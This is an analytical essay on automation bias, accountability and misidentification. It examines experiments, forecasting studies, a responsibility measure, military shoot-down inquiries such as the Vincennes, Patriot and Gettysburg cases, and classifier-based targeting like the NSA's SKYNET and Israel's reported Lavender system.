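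Everyone read the same basic description of the dashboard. One group also read a warning that similar systems made errors and that verifying the ratings was essential. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Instruction | Detailed pages opened, first task | Correct choices out of 5, first task | Correct choices out of 5, second task | Own rating of decisions, out of 5 |
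|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description only | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 | 3.72 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 | 4.16 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detailed pages people opened in the first task, while the reminder had no significant effect on checking. Neither instruction significantly improved people's choices, but people who got the warning rated their own decisions significantly higher than people who got only the basic description rated theirs. A similar warning might make an analyst at the coastal post more confident without improving the analyst's assessments.

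The task was too easy to be a good test of whether checking helps, since every group chose more than four of the five best applicants on average. People who opened more of the applicants' pages tended to choose better, but that might be because careful people do both.

The evidence that the reminder failed is also weak. The reminded group opened 2.2 more detailed pages than the group with the basic description, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more, so the reminder's effect could be as large as the warning's. The warned group opened 4.7 more pages than the reminded group, but given the published averages and spreads, chance could plausibly produce a gap that large. The experiment gives some evidence that warnings increase checking, but does not establish that they work better than reminders.

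Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the reminder failed because accountability improves performance when it concerns how people decide, not how the decision turns out. This does not fit their experiment well, because the reminded group expected questions about its reasoning. A weak sense of responsibility is not a convincing explanation either, because the reminded group reported a stronger sense of responsibility than the group with the basic description (3.5 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale).

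If the warning did work better, the most likely explanation is that it gave people reason to think they would find mistakes, while the reminder did not. Seeing a system's errors firsthand may be more persuasive than a written warning. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a system make errors during training relied on it less afterwards.

### Answering for the result or the reasoning

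Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, where analysts answer for whether an assessment was right, from process accountability, where they answer for how they reached it. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, set out the arguments for each in intelligence agencies. The argument for process accountability is that analysts cannot control events, and punishing them for bad luck encourages them to favor the safe consensus view. But process accountability can turn into a ritual in which analysts focus on looking rigorous.

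Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared accountability for accuracy with accountability for process in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA. Over ten months, 1,850 people gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as a North Korean missile test before a certain date. All had the same training, which included the use of base rates. The researchers randomly chose whether to score each person on accuracy, on process or equally on both. The process score depended partly on how actively people researched and updated their forecasts, and partly on how useful others found their written reasons.

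Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave probability p to the answer that turned out to be right scores

Brier score = 2(1 − p)²

The averaged forecasts scored 0.277 under outcome accountability, 0.297 under both kinds and 0.330 under process accountability, where lower scores are better. A forecaster would get the same scores by always giving the right answer a probability of 63%, 61% and 59% respectively, so outcome accountability had a real but modest advantage. People under process accountability wrote explanations that improved other people's forecasts more, which also matters in an agency where analysts use one another's reports as evidence.

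In a separate comparison, outcome-accountable forecasters scored 0.282 and people with no accountability scored 0.411. This much larger difference is harder to interpret, because the people with no accountability also received no training or feedback. Training seemed to have little effect on outcome-accountable forecasters, but feedback may have had a large effect.

Lack of feedback is also the main obstacle to using outcome accountability at the coastal post. The forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month, but the analyst may never learn whose radar was transmitting. If superiors investigate only the mistakes that cause an incident, the analyst will answer for a few unlucky cases and learn little from the rest. Tests with planted recordings would provide regular feedback. For real signals, superiors could ask what evidence the analyst looked at besides the label.

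Even if accountability reduces one kind of error, the analyst's judgement may be no better. Tetlock and Mellers point out that accountability can only change the mix of errors unless it changes the information analysts use or how they use it. In the earlier example of 20,000 intercepts, the classifier produced 95 correct fire-control labels and 398 false ones. Suppose a commander complains about false alarms, and the analyst responds by dismissing 40% of the labels at random. False reports fall from 398 to about 239, but correct reports also fall, from 95 to 57. If the analyst instead reports only the labels that the camera supports, the analyst still makes 57 correct reports but only about 12 false ones. A commander who counted only false alarms would see an improvement in both cases, but the analyst is better at telling real radars from false labels only in the second.

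Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience's views. An analyst who learns of it afterwards can no longer check the evidence, only defend the decision. If a commander has already announced that the signal must be a warship, the analyst has an incentive to agree. The commander should therefore ask for reasons before the analyst decides, and withhold any opinion until the analyst has answered.

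### How much the analyst contributes

An analyst who has nothing but the label may feel accountable and still have no way to improve on it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of how much a person adds to decisions made with a machine. With X for the person's choice and Y for the machine's label, it is

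responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(X | Y) is how unpredictable the person's choices remain once the label is known. Douer and Meyer call the ratio the person's causal responsibility. It describes an average over many decisions, whereas causal responsibility in the collision example concerned a single outcome.

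Suppose half the labels at the coastal post are "fire-control" and half are "navigation", and the analyst must choose between the two. An analyst who accepts every label makes each choice half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. But anyone who knew the labels could predict every choice, so H(X | Y) is 0 and the analyst's contribution is 0 / 1, or 0%. If the analyst instead rejects one in 20 labels of each kind, H(X | Y) is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits, so the contribution is 29%. Rejecting one in five raises it to 72%.

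The measure describes influence, so a superior who used it to judge diligence or skill could reward the wrong person. An analyst who ignored the labels and tossed a coin would score 100%, while one who checked every label thoroughly and found them all correct would score 0, the same as one who accepted them all without checking. An analyst who scored 0 may still have been able to change the outcome of a particular case. If an analyst who accepted every label could have prevented the collision by rejecting one, accepting it was among the causes.

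The measure is more useful for examining claims that a human is in control. Douer and Meyer calculated what a rational user would contribute if the user and the machine's designers agreed on how serious each mistake would be. When the machine was more than twice as good as the human at distinguishing targets from other objects, the human contributed less than 20%, even with the final say over every decision. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies that keep a human "in the loop" can be misleading. Their calculation ignores time pressure and assumes that the conditions of use stay the same, which staff at a coastal post cannot rely on. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which applies the measure, describes itself as a proof of concept.

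### What actors and observers believed

People's beliefs about responsibility may differ from their actual contribution. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) therefore distinguishes the contribution a rational person would make, the contribution people actually make and the contribution they think they make. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) reports a study of all three with 30 pairs of engineering students. In each pair, one student (the actor) used the height of a rectangle and help from an alert system to judge whether a factory item was defective, while the other (the observer) sat behind and watched. Each pair used one system that was about as good as the actor at telling the items apart and another that was much better.

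| Actor's responsibility | System as good as the actor | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for a rational actor | 69% | 12% |
| Measured from actors' choices | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Actors and observers both recognised that the actor contributed less with the better system, but observers saw a smaller difference. Douer and Meyer warn that a manager in the observer's position may blame a user for a bad outcome when the user was right to trust the system. They cite an earlier study in which managers held control-room operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. The student experiment is weaker evidence for that warning because a rating from 1 to 7 cannot be compared directly with a percentage, so it does not show whether actors or observers were closer to the truth.

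Actors were biased too, rating the weaker system's ability below their own although the researchers had made the two equal. They also relied too little on the better system. The published response rates imply that they classified about 81% of items correctly with it, when they would have classified 87% correctly by always following it. A supervisor who responded to their mistakes by urging them to trust the system less would probably have made them even less accurate.

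## Investigations of misidentified aircraft

The people in these experiments knew that a mistake would hurt nobody. Official inquiries into shoot-downs concern crews who believed they faced an attack and fired on an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Four such cases are Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, a British Tornado in 2003, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020 and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2024. None is known to have depended on a machine-learning classifier. They are still relevant to the coastal analyst's work because each crew had to combine a machine's output with what colleagues said and what they expected to see, and everyone later learned what the aircraft was.

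### What the *Vincennes* recorded

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later two of the cruiser's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and also sent them identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, radio signals that an aircraft's transponder answers automatically with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III.

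The ship's data tapes survived, so Fogarty could compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew reported during the engagement and later that day (*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988).

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily to 13,500 feet | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
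| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Aircraft type | None | F-14 fighter |

The Mode II code probably came from another aircraft and was read correctly. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner on a console as it left Bandar Abbas, but the equipment stayed set to receive replies from the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have replied with code 1100. The supervisor, not the Aegis computers, attached that code to the airliner's track, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used it. At the coastal post, a program could make a similar mistake by merging pulses from two ships.

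The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuits, and another crew member typed "F-14" beside the track on a large display. From then on, the display showed a human conclusion alongside the system's measurements. The tactical information coordinator queried the airliner again and got only a Mode III reply, but he too became convinced that it was an F-14. When one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the report.

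The same coordinator then reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him, and later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." The large display could not show altitude. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the investigation as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached that view independently. If they had picked it up from the coordinator, their agreement was no more independent evidence than a label that comes back to the coastal analyst from a regional database.

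Investigators never settled why the coordinator reported a descent. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what he already expects. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The crew's memories do little to settle the question. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

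### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

The investigation of Flight 655 does not support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output under extreme stress. They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which was left to human judgement. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, and a crew member first designated the track "unknown, assumed enemy". The Mode III code fitted an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because Iranian military aircraft had used every IFF mode and sometimes followed civilian air routes.

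Aegis held correct measurements that the crew overlooked, and Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But the crew did not reject a correct label, because Aegis had not produced one. They did not show automation bias either, since the false reports came from people. Training them to trust Aegis's identifications would therefore have been pointless, whereas an altitude figure on the large display, an option Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider, would have shown the captain that the aircraft was climbing.

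Experience may also have misled the crew about the base rate, the share of aircraft over the Gulf that were airliners. In the month before the shoot-down, US ships in the area challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including Iranian military aircraft 125 times and commercial aircraft only twice. However, crews presumably challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic centre in one week that July, so the record of challenges was a bad guide to the share of airliners. The identification supervisor looked at a schedule that listed Flight 655, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

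### A Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed its crew of two. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system labelled the Tornado on the battery crew's screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them.

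Patriot's computer classified objects as anti-radiation missiles by fixed criteria, including an object's flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. The designers had based these criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and they were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

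The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats more than to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

They also had almost no independent evidence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Tornado did not answer an IFF query, most likely because its transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The system had already used the lack of a reply in producing the label, so the missing reply did not independently confirm the label, although a crew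 could easily think it did.

The crew's deference was therefore not automation bias in the strict sense, because nothing available to them showed that the label was wrong.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, examined Patriot's performance in the whole war. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. The batteries also shot down a US fighter after classifying it as a ballistic missile. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, over 4,000 for every ballistic missile engaged. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a system that shot down a friendly aircraft only once in every million observations would be expected to shoot down two in two million.

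The board considered Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to these conditions and recommended more operator control. But it accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require such a design. A crew that paused to question every label would have saved the Tornado but might have let a real missile through.

In another incident in the same war, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes the attack as a response to the battery's mistaken tracking of the aircraft. If so, the label "a missile battery's radar is tracking you" would have been accurate, and the pilot was wrong about who was operating the radar.

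### Missing replies over the Red Sea

IFF failed again in the early hours of 22 December 2024, when the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy investigation released a year later, explains that the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and missiles of that kind at the carrier's group that night, sooner than the crew expected.

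The cruiser's IFF system had broken down several times on the deployment, as had Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft exchange their positions. The people on watch did not know that IFF was faulty, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had only recently come on shift. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

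How strongly a missing IFF reply suggests a missile depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. Suppose a crew starts with odds of 1 to 4 that an incoming object is a missile and not a friendly jet, and that missiles never reply. If IFF misses only 1% of friendly jets, no reply is 100 times as likely from a missile, and the odds rise to 25 to 1, a probability of 96%. If IFF misses half of them, no reply is only twice as likely from a missile, and the probability is 33%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew who wrongly assume the 1% rate can reason correctly and still be 96% sure the object is a missile when the probability is 33%.

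The *Gettysburg*'s crew had more information than the Patriot crew did. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown them that the aircraft were friendly. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Of the four cases, this is the closest to automation bias, although missing information seems to have misled the crew more than a wrong recommendation did.

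The Navy also traced the mistake to the way it had organised the ships. The *Gettysburg* was in charge of the group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's strikes. Its crew had reduced their radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the practice of speaking up when a crew member thinks a colleague is wrong.

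Once the missiles were in the air, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave an order to hold fire. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might not have prevented the second launch.

### A radar that was pointing the wrong way

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. Iranian forces were expecting retaliation. An air-defence unit of the Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting that its forces had shot down the plane.

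Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board found in its 2021 final report that the crew had not realigned the radar with north after the unit moved, so every direction it displayed was wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but on the operator's screen it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator identified it as a hostile target and tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the required approval.

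The radar had detected a real aircraft. The operator could have watched the screen longer without finding the mistake, because the misalignment affected everything on it in the same way. Air traffic controllers knew which flight had just departed. A single check with them or a second radar would probably have exposed the error, so the failed message was as important as the misaligned radar.

### Identity and intent

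In all four cases a crew got the identity wrong, but the mistake about identity did not always settle the question of intent.

| Aircraft | What the crew took it for | Why they expected an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | An F-14 fighter | It approached the ship, did not answer warnings and was reportedly descending |
| British Tornado | An anti-radiation missile | A missile of this kind is itself an attack |
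| Flight 752 | A hostile target | It appeared to be flying towards Tehran during an alert |
| US Navy F/A-18s | Anti-ship cruise missiles | A missile of this kind is itself an attack |

A missile flying at a ship or a radar has no peaceful purpose. Once the Patriot and *Gettysburg* crews had accepted that identification, they had nothing left to infer, and the decision to fire depended on whether it was right. A label such as "fire-control radar" leaves more to infer, and so did "F-14". Even a correct identification of an F-14 would not have shown that its pilot meant to attack. Iranian F-14s had flown patrols from Bandar Abbas in the previous days, and US ships had challenged seven of them in about two weeks. On 2 July a US warship had warned one away.

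The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat. He considered how far from his ship it would pass, an F-14's ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and past events. Most of these reasons would have applied to a real F-14, so he could judge the aircraft's intent correctly without identifying it. But his position was easier because the aircraft was heading for the *Vincennes* and his crew were not in a gun battle.

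The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about which mistake mattered most on the *Vincennes*. Crowe argued that without the F-14 report the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. In his view, the captain fired because the aircraft was approaching and silent, and there was little time. General George Crist of US Central Command thought that the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, a better identification system would have helped only if it could positively recognise an airliner.

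The airliner's silence was weak evidence of hostility. Fogarty thought its pilots were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

### The consequences for those involved

Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone on the *Vincennes*. He accepted that people had made mistakes but found no negligence. Crist sent the air-warfare adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for not checking the information he gave the captain. Crowe advised against the letter, partly because the publicity would defeat the purpose of a private reprimand, and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn. Carlucci announced changes to the ships' displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The United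 States later agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents.

Nobody faced charges or discipline over the Tornado either. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules, the classification criteria and the training among the causes. In a statement to Parliament, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) concluded that the incident had no single cause. The crew could explain their decision by pointing to the rules and the label, but neither published account names anyone who had to answer for the rules or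 the label.

In April 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people over the downing of Flight 752. The unit's commander received the longest sentence, reportedly ten years in prison, and the others received between one and three years. Many of the victims' families rejected the trial as a sham that protected more senior officials. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice later that year.

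The Navy has kept most of the consequences for the *Gettysburg*'s crew secret. The investigation placed most of the blame on the captain and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". He left the ship in January 2025, but The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, so it may not have been a punishment. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved" and felt no obligation to publish the results. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, acknowledged that he had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk. The jets' crews had seen no sign that anyone was correcting the problem or being held to account, so they had already described the incident to squadron mates, in accounts that later reached social media.

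The captains of the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* received opposite verdicts partly because the investigators applied different standards. Fogarty judged the *Vincennes* captain by the information he had used, including false reports from people he trusted, and found that he had acted prudently. The later investigators judged the *Gettysburg* captain by all the information available to him, and added that he had been able to understand and mitigate his equipment's faults and his watch team's weaknesses. The *Vincennes* captain would have looked worse by that standard, because nearby consoles showed the correct altitude. An analyst who accepts a wrong label could likewise be judged blameless or negligent, depending on whether superiors consider what the analyst knew or could have found out.

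### What case reports cannot show

Investigators already know that the aircraft was friendly or civilian, so they can easily see the evidence against the crew's identification. An officer's remark about a commercial aircraft stands out in the *Vincennes* report because he was right. The same crew must have heard other warnings and guesses that proved wrong. A good timeline limits the effect of hindsight by showing what each person saw and when, but investigators still choose which moments to examine.

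The reports also can't provide an error rate. Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times before the *Gettysburg* fired on the jets, but no comparable public record counts how often crews identified the attackers correctly. The four shoot-downs therefore don't show how often crews follow a wrong label, a rate that laboratory experiments can at least measure for their own tasks. Near misses may never become public. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that after a US F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026, possibly because of friendly fire, an official said near-fratricides there had been common.

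The record also includes failures to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the US frigate *Stark*, whose crew did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. Afterwards the Navy made clear to its commanders that they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first, and Fogarty lists the *Stark* among the influences on the decision to fire at Flight 655. The *Vincennes* and *Stark* cases, each studied alone, might lead to opposite conclusions about whether crews should wait longer before firing.

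Investigators also find it hard to tell which of many contributing factors were decisive. The British board found that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification, but it did not rank the other factors. The Defense Science Board admitted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. Fogarty had excellent recordings from Aegis but could not recover what the captain's console had displayed, and he had neither the airliner's flight recorder nor its wreckage.

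In every case, the state whose forces fired, or an ally whose aircraft was involved, carried out the main published inquiry. Such investigators have access to crews and recordings that outsiders lack, but they also have an interest in protecting their own side. In his endorsement, Crowe placed the principal responsibility for the loss of Flight 655 on Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The short American account of the Tornado shootdown attributes the misidentification to the British aircraft's transponder, while the British report also criticises the American criteria, rules and training. A Canadian government team that reviewed the loss of Flight 752 found no evidence that anyone had planned it, but did not accept Iran's account as a full explanation.

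Findings that embarrass the investigator's own side deserve more weight. Crowe first told the public that Flight 655 was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three. Fogarty, a US admiral, had little reason to falsely report that the airliner was climbing in its proper corridor, and the ship's tapes supported him. His opinion that nobody was negligent has no comparable support, because no recording could confirm it and the Navy benefited from it.

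## Reports on classifiers and targeting systems in use

Fogarty could check the *Vincennes* crew's memories against the ship's tapes, but evidence about how governments use classifiers today is rarely as good. It comes from leaked slides, unnamed officers and official statements, which often conflict. In Pakistan, the US National Security Agency (NSA) scored mobile phones by how closely their users behaved like al-Qaeda couriers. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers described a system that marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants, but their army rejects that description. In the Iranian town of Minab, American missiles hit a primary school that a military database still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The reported cause was the outdated entry, not a classifier's mistake, but the case shows in unusual detail how a wrong identification can pass through a targeting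 system.

### Phones that moved like couriers

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces top-secret NSA slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked. NSA staff had linked a handful of phones to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and they wanted to find other people who used phones in similar ways. They used metadata, which shows where a phone was and which numbers it contacted but not what anyone said. They scanned about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) seen in Pakistan. The number of people was smaller, since one person can have several selectors.

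The classifier compared phones on 80 features. The Intercept (2015) lists behaviour that interested the NSA, including round trips from Peshawar to Lahore, overnight travel, visits to airports, taking only incoming calls, and often changing handsets or SIM cards. The version that worked best was a random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees for each phone.

The NSA had only seven known courier phones (strictly, seven pairs of a phone number and a SIM card). Staff held out one at a time, trained the classifier to distinguish the other six from random Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the one held out. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. The table shows the percentage of random phones falsely flagged when the threshold was low enough to catch half of the known couriers, and the number of false alarms this implies among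 55 million phones.

| Method | False alarms, with half of couriers missed | Implied false alarms among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier phone | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra training examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) gives the figure of 99,000. The arithmetic is right, but the figure is a projection from a test on 100,000 phones, and nothing in the slides shows that the NSA ever treated 99,000 phone users as suspects. The lower rate of 0.008% corresponds to eight false alarms in that test, so chance alone could put the true number of false alarms for Pakistan anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

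Even 4,400 false positives is a lot when couriers are so rare. If 200 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the better version would flag 100 of them, and about one in 45 flagged phones would be a courier's. With the version that has a 0.18% false-positive rate, it would be about one in a thousand. This is the same base-rate problem as in the coastal strait example, on a much larger scale.

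The miss rate is even less certain than the false-alarm rate. With seven phones, "half" must mean three or four, and a classifier that found four of the seven might in the long run find anywhere from 18% to 90% of couriers. That range assumes the seven were typical. If some of them belonged to people who travelled together, the classifier could have found the held-out phone because it resembled a companion's, which would be little evidence that it could find a courier from another network.

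Nextgov quotes a harsher criticism from Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Ball argued that if the NSA used the same records to train and test the model, its estimate of how well the model worked was worthless. That would be true, but the slides describe holding each courier out of the training data, so the criticism does not seem to apply to the seven phones. It may apply more to the extra training examples, which staff found by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The slides do not show whether staff also used those phones to measure success. If they did, they were testing the classifier partly on phones chosen for the behaviour it was meant to detect.

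The NSA also ran the classifier on all 55 million phones and looked at the 500 with the highest scores. It already had 21 of them under surveillance, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one. The staff took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". The result is evidence that the scores were far better than chance at finding people the NSA was interested in. But these people were not all couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service. The test could not show whether the other 479 phones belonged to undiscovered couriers, lorry drivers or other people who travelled a lot.

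### A journalist with a high score

One slide names Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable user of the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, gives his number on a US terrorism watch list, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

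Zaidan's work explains the score well enough. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and al-Qaeda had delivered recordings of bin Laden to him. A reporter on that subject travels to the same places as a courier, meets some of the same people, and has good reason to be careful with phones. The classifier had learned to find people who moved and called like couriers, and Zaidan probably did. It would be a mistake to infer from such behaviour that someone belongs to al-Qaeda. Phone records could not distinguish a journalist from a courier, just as radar tracking could not distinguish a warning from an attack, because in each case the two purposes produce much the same behaviour.

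The al-Qaeda label probably did not come from the classifier either. The Intercept points out that Zaidan already had a watch-list number, which suggests an earlier file, and that the presentation offers no evidence for the designation. The slide is therefore a poor demonstration that the classifier works. A reader who trusted either the classifier or the watch list would take the match as support for the other, without learning why Zaidan was listed. If he was listed because of his reporting trips, the score and the listing both resulted from the same behaviour and are not independent evidence against him.

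No public evidence shows that a drone strike followed from a SKYNET score, though some coverage suggested that SKYNET might have selected people for strikes. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not describing SKYNET. The slides label their results preliminary. In a second presentation that The Intercept published, the courier models are one of several inputs, along with travel patterns and shared contacts. A suspected courier is also valuable alive, because he may lead to the people whose messages he carries. The CIA found bin Laden's hiding place partly by tracking a courier's calls.

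Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, alleging that SKYNET had led officials to put him on a list of people to be killed. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let him cite the leaked slides but dismissed his claim in 2018. He had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been the target of a strike, and the judge called the link between that list and the kill list "mere speculation". The judge ruled only on Zaidan's allegations, before any evidence came out, so the decision does not establish that no such link existed.

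### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The evidence about Gaza comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who said they had used software called Lavender. Their accounts are the basis of an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published in April 2024. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad in the first weeks of the war. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The officers also said they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

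The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this. In a reply to the Guardian, which the IDF published, it denies using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. A longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026, also covers Habsora, a system that suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate.

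| Question | Officers quoted by +972 and Local Call | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A system that marks people as suspected militants | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| What does a listing mean? | Officers could treat it as sufficient | It can't be the sole basis for identifying a target |
| Who checks it? | An officer, for about 20 seconds | An analyst independently, then an authorised officer |
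| How often is it wrong? | About one time in ten | No figure, but such tools reduce errors |

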